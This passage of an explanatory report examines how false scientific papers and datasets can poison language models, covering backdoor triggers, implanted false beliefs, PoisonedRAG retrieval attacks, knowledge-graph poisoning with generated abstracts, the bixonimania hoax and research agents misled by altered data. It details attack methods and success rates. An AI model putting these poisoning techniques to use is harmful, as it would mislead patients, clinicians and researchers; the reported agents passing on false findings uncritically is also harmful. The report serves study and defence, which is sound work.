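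| Mislabelled pictures of handwritten digits | Misreading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the model gave no German answers, and general instructions had no effect in the bird experiment either. But in the experiment with answers that cheat on grading, one common set of general instructions still raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers from 6.7% to 9.7%. With 100,000 clean lists, the effect also required about 500 poisoned ones.

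Screening training data in parts could therefore miss a poisoned set. A developer might train a small model on a suspicious set of documents, see nothing wrong and add the set to the corpus, where the other data could bring out the effect. But Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, mostly of two small language models, so it is unknown whether this also happens in pretraining.

The result without a trigger may be the most relevant one for false papers. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried, including some that had previously given German answers more than 90% of the time. An ordinary belief shift has no trigger, so there is no reason to expect true papers to strengthen it in this way. But a group of false papers could accidentally create a trigger if they shared a feature that true papers lacked,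 such as a paper mill's stock wording. A model might then learn to repeat their claim mainly when a question contained that feature, and tests with ordinary questions would underestimate the damage.

### Why a scientific claim is different from a trigger

The result about 250 documents depends on the trigger being rare. Nobody else uses the attacker's phrase, so gibberish follows it every time it appears in the training data. Adding a trillion tokens of clean text doesn't change that, because none of it contains the phrase. Clean text can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, as training on other subjects gradually changes the parameters the backdoor depends on.

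A scientific claim usually has competition. Suppose that f documents support a false answer to a question and t documents support the true one. The false share of the relevant text is

f / (f + t)

For a secret trigger, t is zero, so the share is 100% regardless of the size of the corpus. For glyphosate, 250 false papers would make up about 4%, as calculated earlier, if every existing study supported the opposite conclusion. To make up half, the attacker would need as many papers as the rest of the field has produced. A language model learns to predict what usually follows in a given context, so as a rough guess, 250 false papers would lead it to give the false answer about 4% of the time.

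On this reasoning, the right measure is the number of false papers relative to other documents on the same topic, not their total number or their share of the whole corpus. If a developer doubled the corpus by adding novels and computer code, the competition on glyphosate would stay the same. If the developer instead added a publisher's archive of toxicology papers, the competition would grow and the attacker's 250 papers would count for less, even though the corpus had hardly changed in size.

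The formula is only a starting point, because models don't give every document equal weight. Alber and colleagues' topics averaged well over 200,000 mentions each in The Pile, so a few thousand false articles about vaccines should have made little difference if each mention counted equally. But many of those mentions may have been passing references, while every false article was entirely about its subject. The attack also had a weaker effect than a backdoor. It made harmful answers somewhat more common, whereas Souly and colleagues' trigger changed nearly everything the model wrote after it.

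Later training may correct a false claim about a common drug more easily than it removes a backdoor with a secret trigger. The clean examples a developer uses for fine-tuning may well include accurate answers about the drug, but they will almost certainly never include the trigger, so nothing in them directly contradicts the backdoor.

The comparison with a trigger works best for a subject that hardly anyone has written about. The name of an invented disease or an obscure compound may appear only in the attacker's papers, like a secret phrase, and a user who asks about it supplies the trigger without knowing it. Bixonimania was such a name. A few hundred papers on a subject like that might be enough to poison a model of any size, but the figure of 250 gives almost no guidance for a widely studied subject such as glyphosate.

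## Whether false papers can outweigh true ones in training

Nobody appears to have trained a large model on a realistic mix of fraudulent and genuine papers, so the evidence on their relative influence comes from experiments with general knowledge, brand names, arithmetic and invented claims. These experiments suggest that true papers protect a model mainly by outnumbering false ones, and that being true helps only slightly, if at all.

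### Measuring a model's belief

Most of these experiments use the measure of belief introduced earlier, the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of a false one (ΔLL). An answer may consist of several tokens, so its log-likelihood is a sum over them:

log p(answer | question) = Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 as the capital of France and "Marseille" 0.03. The true answer is 20 times as likely, so ΔLL is log 20, or about 3. If false text changed the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.2, Paris would be only 1.5 times as likely as Marseille, and ΔLL would fall to about 0.4.

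ΔLL can make a model look more truthful than it is, because it compares the true answer with only one false one. If half the statements about a fact in the training text were true and the other half were split evenly among ten errors, a model that copied these frequencies would give the true answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. ΔLL would be log 10, or about 2.3, which looks like a clear preference for the truth, yet the model would be wrong half the time.

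Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured the size of this distortion by training small models on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For 87% of the problems, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution to the wrong one it had seen. But when Krestnikov added up the probabilities of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, the correct one accounted for only 59% of the total. The distortion matters less for a planted claim, because an attacker's papers would all give the same false answer.

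Training a model to prefer a false answer also doesn't determine how it will answer related questions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught eight models false capitals, such as Berlin for France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. The researchers then had a simple program pick the capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of a given four. The program picked the false capital just 2 to 14 percentage points more often than with models that had learned the true capitals. Other mistakes also became more common, and with one model the program's overall accuracy fell by 26 points. Testing with direct questions can therefore overstate how often a false belief will decide an outcome, while missing other errors that the training causes.

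### Changing the balance in an update

In *Layer of Truth* (2025, revised 2026), Churina and colleagues directly tested how the balance of true and false text affects models. They paired facts with plausible errors, such as naming the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal. They produced texts supporting either the fact or the error in several styles, including news stories, forum posts and academic prose. They then continued pretraining four models, with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, on mixtures of these texts.

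| False share of the text about a fact | False answers | False share of answers that matched either version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | About 7–14% |
| 50% | 27–33% | About 36–51% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% | About 70% or more |

The last column is a rough calculation that excludes answers matching neither version, which typically made up 25% to 35% of the total. The abstract gives a figure of over 55% for mixtures with 50% to 100% false text, but in the detailed results only mixtures with at least 90% false text reached that figure.

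Among answers that matched either the true or the false version of a fact, the share that were false roughly followed the share of false text in the update. The formula f / (f + t) predicts this if f and t count only the text in the update. The original pretraining data had presumably included most of these facts many times, but a much smaller amount of new text largely overrode it. If real updates work the same way, an attacker's false papers would need to outnumber only the true papers in the update, not every true paper published on the subject.

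These results may not apply to a developer's update, mainly because Churina and colleagues trained the models only on text about the test facts. Such an update would cover thousands of other subjects, and the true facts would often appear in passing. The training also seems to have damaged the models. After about 300 steps, a poisoned model asked to justify a false answer gave a coherent but false explanation. After more than 1,000 steps, it still gave the false answer, but the explanation broke down into repetition or fragments. Commonsense reasoning also got much worse, whereas a similar update without false statements caused only a modest decline. A developer would probably notice this damage, even without knowing which facts had changed.

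The planted answers also carried over only partly to Russian. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of the errors matched neither version. A check in one language could therefore underestimate the effect in another.

### Planting a preference during pretraining

In the brand experiments described earlier, Graf and colleagues added their poison during pretraining. It consisted of short questions and answers about three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The answers always favoured the first company in each pair. The researchers used 40 examples per pair as poison and kept another 20 for testing. They then checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to an answer praising the favoured company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

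At a poison rate of 0.001%, the lowest tested, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured name 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap fell from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3, which could easily be chance with 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

These results also bear on whether the amount of poison or its share matters more for beliefs. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so it is possible to estimate how much poison each one saw and compare models that saw similar amounts:

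| Model size (parameters) | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Rise after pretraining | Rise left after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
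| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

The 709-million-parameter model saw about 11 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but similar amounts of poison moved both models to a similar degree before fine-tuning. The comparison between the 150-million and 1.3-billion models is less close, but the effect shrank by less than a third while the clean text grew almost ninefold. Before fine-tuning, planted preferences therefore behaved somewhat like the backdoors that Souly and colleagues created with a fixed number of documents.

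True papers may still be able to dilute false ones. Larger models learn more from each example, which may have hidden some dilution. Ordinary web pages also rarely argue that Renault is better than Citroën on rough roads, so little text directly contradicted the poison. Questions about which brand is better also have no plainly true answer. Zhang and colleagues, whose test Graf and colleagues adapted, did include outright errors, but only at the higher poison rate of 0.1%.

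The poison was also repetitive. Even at the lowest rate, the largest model must have been trained on each of the 40 examples a couple of hundred times. Developers remove most such duplicates, so an attacker would need many different papers.

### Agreement, plausibility and prestige

Whether a false claim influences a model as much as an equally common true one seems to depend on whether the false sources agree with each other. In Krestnikov's experiment, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions when the errors were random. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solutions got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the model's size. Copying the frequencies in the training data would give 50%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

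So the models did not favor correct solutions over consistent errors, except when a false rule affected only the first multiplication in a problem, where the correct solutions got 55.6%. Even the advantage over random errors did not appear in the three smaller models in the main experiment. These are tiny models solving school mathematics, but the result fits the earlier distinction between contamination and steering, because unrelated errors split the probability between them and a campaign's papers would not.

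The style of fake papers may help the attacker a little, because a competent fake is formal and has few spelling mistakes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that when sources conflict, models learn faster from text with these qualities and favour its claims. The preference was stronger in larger models.

Prestige seems to matter much less. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on fabricated documents to test how firmly false claims could be implanted. In most tests they trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 documents about a single claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Crediting the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect in some tests, though it also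 made the documents more generic. If the same is true of papers, a respected journal's name helps an attacker only by getting the paper into the training data.

The model's prior knowledge had a much larger effect. Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims, ranging from invented news too recent for the model to have read about, through technical errors that sound reasonable, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air, to "egregious" falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. When challenged, the models kept asserting most of the plausible claims but often stopped asserting the egregious ones. The probability that a model gave a false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in how well the training worked, on most measures.

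This is a greater concern in specialised fields than for well-established facts such as gravity, because a false claim that a little-known molecule promotes tumour growth contradicts nothing that most people know or most models have learned.

### Well-studied and obscure topics

If an attacker got 250 false papers on a topic into the training data, the false papers would make up about 2% of the total if the topic had 10,000 true ones (250 / 10,250), but about 93% if it had only 20 true ones (250 / 270).

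In *Layer of Truth*, false answers were rare when 10% of the text was false, but outnumbered true ones when 90% was. If papers had the same effect, the 250 false papers would hardly change a model's answers about the larger topic but would probably reverse its answers about the smaller one.

Even a well-studied drug can raise questions that few papers address, however. Most papers about a common drug don't address whether it is safe to take with a particular rare medicine. If only 100 of the 10,000 papers address that question, and all 250 of the attacker's do, 71% of the papers on it are false. An attacker would therefore do best to choose obscure questions like this one.

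Some evidence from real training data suggests that the balance of documents for and against a claim affects whether models repeat it. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) asked models about disputed medical claims, such as that chelation therapy treats cancer. Four general models rejected the claims in 85% of their answers and supported them in 10%. The three with open training data seemed more likely to repeat a claim if more of the documents about it were supportive. Because nobody planted these documents for an experiment, the setting is realistic, but something else could explain the link.

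Other findings count against treating the 93% as a forecast, because they suggest a model may not learn much from 270 papers of any kind. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many relevant documents were in its pretraining data, and presents evidence that the relationship is causal. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) likewise found that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. A model trained on 20 true papers and 250 false ones would probably learn the true claim only weakly, but it may learn the false one weakly too, and its answer could then be little more than a guess.

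Slocum and colleagues' models typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, to adopt a false claim. At 6,000 tokens each, 250 full papers would total 1.5 million tokens, near the bottom of that range. However, only part of each paper would state the claim, while Slocum and colleagues wrote every document to reinforce it. Their documents also made up half of the training text, while an attacker's papers would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

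*Layer of Truth* found that the same schedule of false text shifted familiar facts more than specialised or time-specific ones. The opposite should have happened if rarely mentioned facts were always the easiest to change. Churina and colleagues used only 52 subjects, and a small model may not have known the specialised answers well enough for the training to change them much. Still, the result means that obscurity alone does not reliably predict which claims are vulnerable.

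The example is therefore a good reason to check little-studied questions first, but it can't prove that 250 papers would change a model's answer to any of them. Testing that would require a controlled training run on a topic where someone had already counted the true papers.

### Whether corrections help

Retractions often come too late to keep a paper out of training data, and even an early retraction notice helps only if the model connects it with the paper's claim.

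Slocum and colleagues tested a nearly ideal correction by putting a warning at the top of every false document. One version stated that the document was synthetic and was meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version also explained which parts were false. The warnings weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible ones. The models easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them directly, but had evidently learned the claims anyway.

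A developer who adds a notice to a retracted paper in the training data therefore can't assume that the model will discount the findings. Removing the paper is safer. However, the experiment didn't include other documents arguing against the claim, while real training data usually includes criticism of a prominent retracted paper.

Models seem to know very little about retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The papers had all drawn a lot of attention online, so the models were more likely to know about these retractions than about most others.

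| Model | Said the paper had not been retracted | Correctly said it had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 82% | 29 of 161 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 25 of 161 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 19 of 161 |

All three models were wrong about the same 125 papers. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. One model attributed the withdrawal of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data, but according to the official notice, the paper misrepresented where the materials came from and how the team had measured and processed the data. False claims of retraction were rare. When the models had the full text, Thelwall found only 55 among 34,070 papers that were still in good standing.

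Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted. Many of the wrong answers included a remark that the text showed no sign of a retraction, so the models may have searched that text instead of drawing on what they had learned. Asking differently might have produced better answers. The test shows that the models would give a user little warning about the papers, but not whether they treated the papers' findings as true.

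Developers could instead train a poisoned model on correct statements. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, this corrected the models' direct answers, but not always the decisions that depended on them. In one experiment, false capitals had completely replaced the true ones in the training text. After correction, the models preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time. But when a program used their yes-or-no answers to choose among eight cities, it was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88.4% for models that had received the same correction but no poison.

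The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they would in the scientific literature. The program's accuracy with the poisoned models fell from 88.8% to 82.7% after correction, but corrected models that had never seen the false statements did not do consistently better. These results are fairly reassuring, although Tian and Rizoiu tested only one model with a few random seeds.

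Further training on other subjects didn't remove the false capitals. In one test, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Graf and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning removed most of a planted brand preference. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Tian and Rizoiu's models had learned the false capitals thoroughly, while Graf and colleagues' models had only a mild preference.

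A correction can also fix a detail but leave the false story intact. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages based on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The model reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of those included the figure 183. With corrected versions of the posts, it reported arson arrests in 3 of 36 answers.

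In a further test, the researchers changed the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described the charges as "arrests for arson" still produced the false account in 58% of answers. The equivalent in a scientific paper would be a notice that corrected a table but left the abstract's conclusion unchanged.

### Larger models that reason and search

The leading chatbots are far larger than most of the models in these experiments, and results on the effect of size appear to conflict. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference after fine-tuning at the highest poison rate, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Slocum and colleagues tested several families of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and false claims took hold at least as firmly in the larger models as in the smaller ones. The claims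 also took hold very well in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested.

The order of training probably explains much of the difference. Slocum and colleagues gave the false documents to models that were already chatbots, and no later training weakened the effect. Graf and colleagues added the poison first and fine-tuned later, as would happen with a fraudulent paper in a pretraining corpus. Their result is the better guide for such a paper, but they tested models only up to 1.3 billion parameters, so extending the trend to a leading model would be a guess.

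Slocum and colleagues found that more reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently reduce a model's belief in false claims it had been taught. They tested Qwen3-32B, which works through a problem before answering, and asked it to examine its own knowledge for contradictions. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, it described 350°F as common advice but still recommended 450°F.

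A model that reasons without looking anything up can use only what it has learned, so it can catch a false claim if the claim conflicts with something else it knows. It could catch a false claim about gravity this way, but not one about a compound nobody else has studied. Today's leading models reason at much greater length, and developers may train future ones to question their own beliefs, so a test with 1,200 tokens doesn't settle the matter. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to accept whatever false fact appeared in its instructions. When a user challenged it, the model gave up these facts more readily than models that had learned them from documents in training.

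Searching probably makes a bigger difference than reasoning. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that giving models relevant documents made them less dependent on what they had seen in pretraining. A chatbot that searches the web could also look up a retraction, which Thelwall's models had no way to do. For a common drug, a search would bring up many true papers, so a false belief from training might never reach the user. But most of the search results could come from the attacker if a compound had 20 true papers and 250 false ones.

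## Attacks on systems that look up papers and data

Searching can correct an error that a model learned in training, but it also gives attackers another way to mislead the model. A system that answers from search results relies on the highest-ranked documents, and a false paper can reach the top within days of going online.

### Why retrieval takes fewer false papers

Most retrieval systems convert every document in their collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts about similar things. When a user asks a question, the system converts that too, and scores each document by how closely its list matches the question's. A common score is the cosine similarity:

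similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q and d are the embeddings of the question and the document. The score is 1 when the two embeddings, pictured as arrows, point the same way, and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The system then gives the model the k documents with the highest scores, where k is usually a small number such as five or ten.

A false paper therefore only has to outscore the document in kth place for the question the attacker cares about. The size of the collection hardly matters, because papers on other subjects score too low to displace it. A collection could grow from one million papers to 100 million without pushing a false paper about an obscure compound out of the top five, as long as none of the new papers discussed that compound.

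The best rough guide to the effect of false documents in training was their share of the text on a topic, f / (f + t). The same formula applies to retrieval, except that f and t count only the k documents the model receives. When k is 5 and three of the retrieved papers are false, false papers make up 60% of the evidence the model receives, even if hundreds of true papers rank just below the top five.

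Zou, Geng and colleagues measured how often such an attack succeeds in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). For each test question, they chose a wrong answer and had a language model write five short texts supporting it. Each text had to rank among the top results for its question and lead the model to give the wrong answer. When the researchers added these texts to a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, the system gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. In collections of 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, the rate was still above 90%.

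Five planted texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest collection, but the system retrieved five texts at a time, so the planted texts could be all the model read. The attack got weaker when the system retrieved many more texts than the attacker had planted, because the rest were true.

These success rates are close to the best an attacker could hope for. The researchers knew the exact questions in advance, and their texts were already in the collection. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that attacks of this kind assume the attacker knows which collection the system will use. For a paper on the open web, the chance of success is a product of several steps:

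P(false answer) = P(indexed) × P(ranked in the top k) × P(model accepts it)

*PoisonedRAG* tested the last two steps under favourable conditions and took the first for granted.

### Bixonimania from blog post to retraction

The invented eye disease bixonimania is the best-known case in which false papers went through all of these steps on the real web. It took about two years to run its course:

| Date | Event |
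|---|---|
| March 16, 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania |
| April 26, 2024 | First preprint goes online |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| May 6, 2024 | Second preprint goes online |
| November 27, 2024 | A paper in the journal Cureus mentions the disease |
| March 30, 2026 | Cureus retracts that paper |
| April 7, 2026 | Nature reports on the experiment |
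| April 10, 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she wanted to show her students, most of them in medicine, how a passing mention of a disease could end up as a diagnosis. She invented a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to treat both as credible. She put the term "bixonimania" on several sites but did not run a mass campaign.

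The team made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The title of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a trial with "an r-BS design". The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), reached the server on April 15 and was approved ten days later.

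*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* presents a program that supposedly detects the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy. The full text says this is impressive because "this entire paper is made up". The paper also thanks a professor for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise, credits its funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery", and labels one of its references as fictional.

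None of these jokes appears in the abstract, which reads like the summary of an ordinary machine learning study. It describes an analysis of millions of images and estimates that the disease affects one person in 90,000. The only sign that it is fake is that it gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red. A search tool or database that stores only abstracts would miss every open admission that the paper was fake.

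The body of the paper tells doctors that they are likely to mistake bixonimania for conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. Somebody who believed this might buy the glasses and leave an eye infection untreated.

According to Smithsonian magazine, which draws on Nature's report, Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted. Some answers followed direct questions about bixonimania, and others followed questions about eyelid colour and blue light.

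Chatbots rarely suggested bixonimania first. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described pink eyelids, she first got common explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. By then her description was close to the one in the false papers, and no true paper used the disease's name. The published accounts quote individual answers and give no rates, so the case is good evidence that the attack can work but doesn't show how often it does.

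### Training or search?

Nobody has established whether the chatbots learned about bixonimania in training or found it by searching. Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment around Common Crawl, which developers use for training, but she also notes that chatbots take in live information from the internet. Asking the same model about bixonimania with web search on and then off would have helped to tell which it was.

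The dates strongly suggest that the earliest answers came from search rather than pretraining. At the end of April 2024, the first blog post was about six weeks old and the first preprint had been online for less than five days. Developers usually finish collecting pretraining text months before they release a model. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, so it could have found the posts as soon as Bing indexed them.

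The dates also weaken the case as evidence about preprints. The second preprint can't have influenced any answer given in April. Neither preprint was online before April 26, so the blog posts alone were enough to produce any answer given before then.

Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania in 2025. Later answers like this are harder to explain, because by then newer models could have trained on the blog posts and preprints or found them through search.

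### A false disease in a real journal

By 2025 a peer-reviewed paper had also mentioned the disease. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in Haryana, India. Patients with severe darkening reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild darkening. In discussing screens, the paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of periorbital melanosis, linked to blue light, and said research into the mechanism was under way.

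The invented disease provided a scientific-sounding explanation for what seems to have been a genuine observation. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper also made language models more confident that bixonimania was real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. That is plausible, particularly for systems that search, but she doesn't report comparing the chatbots' answers before and after the paper came out.

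Cureus retracted the paper 16 months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), says that the paper included three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and that the editorial staff no longer trust the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagree with the retraction. The notice doesn't name the disease, so a search for "bixonimania" might not find it, and a chatbot that did find it would still lack the name of the fictitious disease.

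The preprint server withdrew the second preprint just over a week later, three days after Nature's report, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". That preprint had been online for 23 months, and the server has also taken down the first one. Several chatbots began to give correct answers after Nature's report. Searches can now find news coverage and a Wikipedia article that describe the disease as a hoax. The quick correction fits the search explanation, because a news story can't change a model's parameters, but developers may also have fixed the answers directly.

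This recovery depended on the team revealing its hoax. A company that invented a disease to sell glasses would have no reason to admit the hoax, and its papers might remain the only search results for that disease.

### One abstract among 3.8 million

False papers can also affect people who never use a chatbot, because researchers search for possible drugs in knowledge graphs built from published papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) built such a graph from 3,818,528 abstracts, covering 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Researchers looking for a treatment can use software to rank every drug by its relevance to a disease, including drugs that no paper has yet connected with it.

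To do this, the software represents each drug, disease and type of relation as a list of numbers. In DistMult, the simplest of the three ranking methods that Yang and colleagues tested, the score for a drug is

score = Σ uᵢ × rᵢ × vᵢ

where u represents the drug, r the relation (such as "treats") and v the disease. Training adjusts the numbers so that links already in the graph score higher than links that aren't. A false link therefore changes the numbers for the drug and the disease, which can raise the drug's rank for that disease.

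Yang and colleagues first tested the effect of one false link by adding it directly to the graph. Before the change, 0.3% of the drugs they were trying to promote ranked first for the target disease and 1.9% were in the top ten. Afterwards, 48.2% ranked first and 64.3% were in the top ten. Of the three methods, ConvE, which shares most of its parameters across the whole graph, was affected somewhat less by a single link than DistMult and ComplEx were.

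An outsider can't edit the graph, so they have to add the false link through a paper. The team tested this on 2,000 unlinked drug-disease pairs. They put each pair's names into a real abstract about something else and ran four programs that extract relations from text. Every program recorded the false relation for at least 30% of the pairs. When the researchers replaced 60% of the words at random, every program still did so for at least 20%. The programs evidently rely on the pattern of a few words, even if the rest of the abstract makes no sense.

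Those abstracts would not fool a human reader, so the team built Scorpius, a system that chooses a link to plant, has ChatGPT write an abstract around it, and uses a smaller biomedical model to revise the text. Adding a single Scorpius abstract to the 3.8 million real ones moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

The sample consisted of 400 pairs, made by matching each of the 80 most frequently mentioned drugs with five random diseases. Because the diseases were random, there were probably few papers on most of the pairs, so one false abstract had little other evidence to compete with and could change the ranking of even these well-known drugs. The same applies to the earlier example of a common drug and a rare medicine taken together.

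Promoting a drug for every disease at once proved harder. Yang and colleagues measured a drug's overall importance with PageRank, a method first used for ranking web pages:

importance(v) = (1 − λ) / N + λ × Σ importance(u) / links(u)

N is the number of entities in the graph, λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over every entity u that links to v. Each entity divides its importance among everything it links to. Adding more false links raised a drug's rank further, but the benefit levelled off at about ten false links. Four of the ten drugs that gained the most reached the top ten with only four false links.

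### Preprints, rare drugs and strict filters

Yang and colleagues also compared a graph built from peer-reviewed papers with one of the same size built from preprints on the biology server bioRxiv. The preprint graph was easier to manipulate at every level of filtering when the attack concerned one disease, but only with the weakest filter when the attack aimed to promote a drug for all diseases. The researchers attribute the difference to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. In both cases the false abstract was already in the collection, so the comparison doesn't measure a further weakness of preprints, which is that they are easier to get online than papers are to get into a journal.

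Rare drugs and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones, probably because they have few links, so one more makes a large difference. Bigger graphs with more kinds of entities were less affected, but when the filter was weak, Scorpius still had a strong effect on the most complex one, which had 120,000 entities of ten types.

The filter, which the researchers call a defender, removes suspicious links before the software ranks any drugs. At the low and medium settings, the promoted drugs still rose substantially in the ranking. At the strict setting they rose much less, but the filter also removed many genuine links, which made the graph less useful. Publishers face the same trade-off when they screen papers. If the filter removes a genuine link, a drug company could miss a treatment.

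When the team used GPT-4 to detect malicious abstracts, 78.2% of them passed its strict setting. Human evaluators also had trouble telling them from abstracts that people had written. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, but a false abstract can be well written and medically plausible, and a reader who sees only the abstract has little to check it against.

Companies already use graphs of this kind. Yang and colleagues mention that the firm MindRank used one called PharmKG to help discover a drug candidate. A drug that poisoning pushed into the top ten of more than 16,000 could be shortlisted for testing, but laboratory experiments would probably show that it doesn't work. The damage would be greater if a chatbot used the graph to answer patients' questions, because nobody would run an experiment first.

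The 71.3% figure doesn't account for the chance that a moderator or editor would reject a fake abstract before it entered the collection, because Yang and colleagues worked on their own copy of the data. Their graph also didn't use publication dates, so it couldn't give less weight to a new claim than to an established one.

### Research agents and altered datasets

Attackers can also target the data that research agents use. The experiments that Gyevnár and colleagues published in July 2026 involved no false papers, only a single altered dataset per run. On each of the five topics, the agents could find one of two false versions of a real dataset:

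| Topic | What the real data supported | What the false versions supported |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination | No significant recent change in the gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants | The gap has grown, or shrunk, since 2021 |
| Fertility in Europe | No strong link with immigration | Rising, or falling, immigration drives fertility down |
| Motivation after using generative AI | Motivation falls on the next task without AI | Motivation rises, or falls much further |
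| Traffic stops in Philadelphia | A roughly steady rate of stops for Black drivers | The rate has fallen, or risen, since 2018 |
| Self-driving cars in California | Fewer accidents than human drivers, by raw counts | Self-driving cars are more dangerous, or much safer |

Depending on the topic, the team invented extra years of data, changed existing values or added a new file. They gave every false version a description arguing for the conclusion it was meant to support, and in some descriptions they criticised the real dataset. One researcher altered the data and another wrote the research requests separately, so that the requests would not be tailored to the fakes. None of the requests mentioned a dataset.

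The three agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each received three versions of every request, ranging from a single neutral sentence to a long request for critical analysis, and ran each version five times, for 450 runs in total. The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56% of all runs, the false findings reached the agent's report without a caveat, which Gyevnár and colleagues counted as a full success for the attacker. In another 9.78%, the findings came with a caveat or some sign of suspicion.

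| Agent | Full success for the attacker | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| All runs | 49.56% | 6.0% |

"Full success" required the false data to reach either the report's statistics or its conclusion, so the total can include reports whose conclusion was sound. The 6% detection figure amounts to 27 of the 450 runs. In 23 of those, the agent attributed the problem to poor methods or reporting errors, and it recognised that someone might have manipulated the data in only four.

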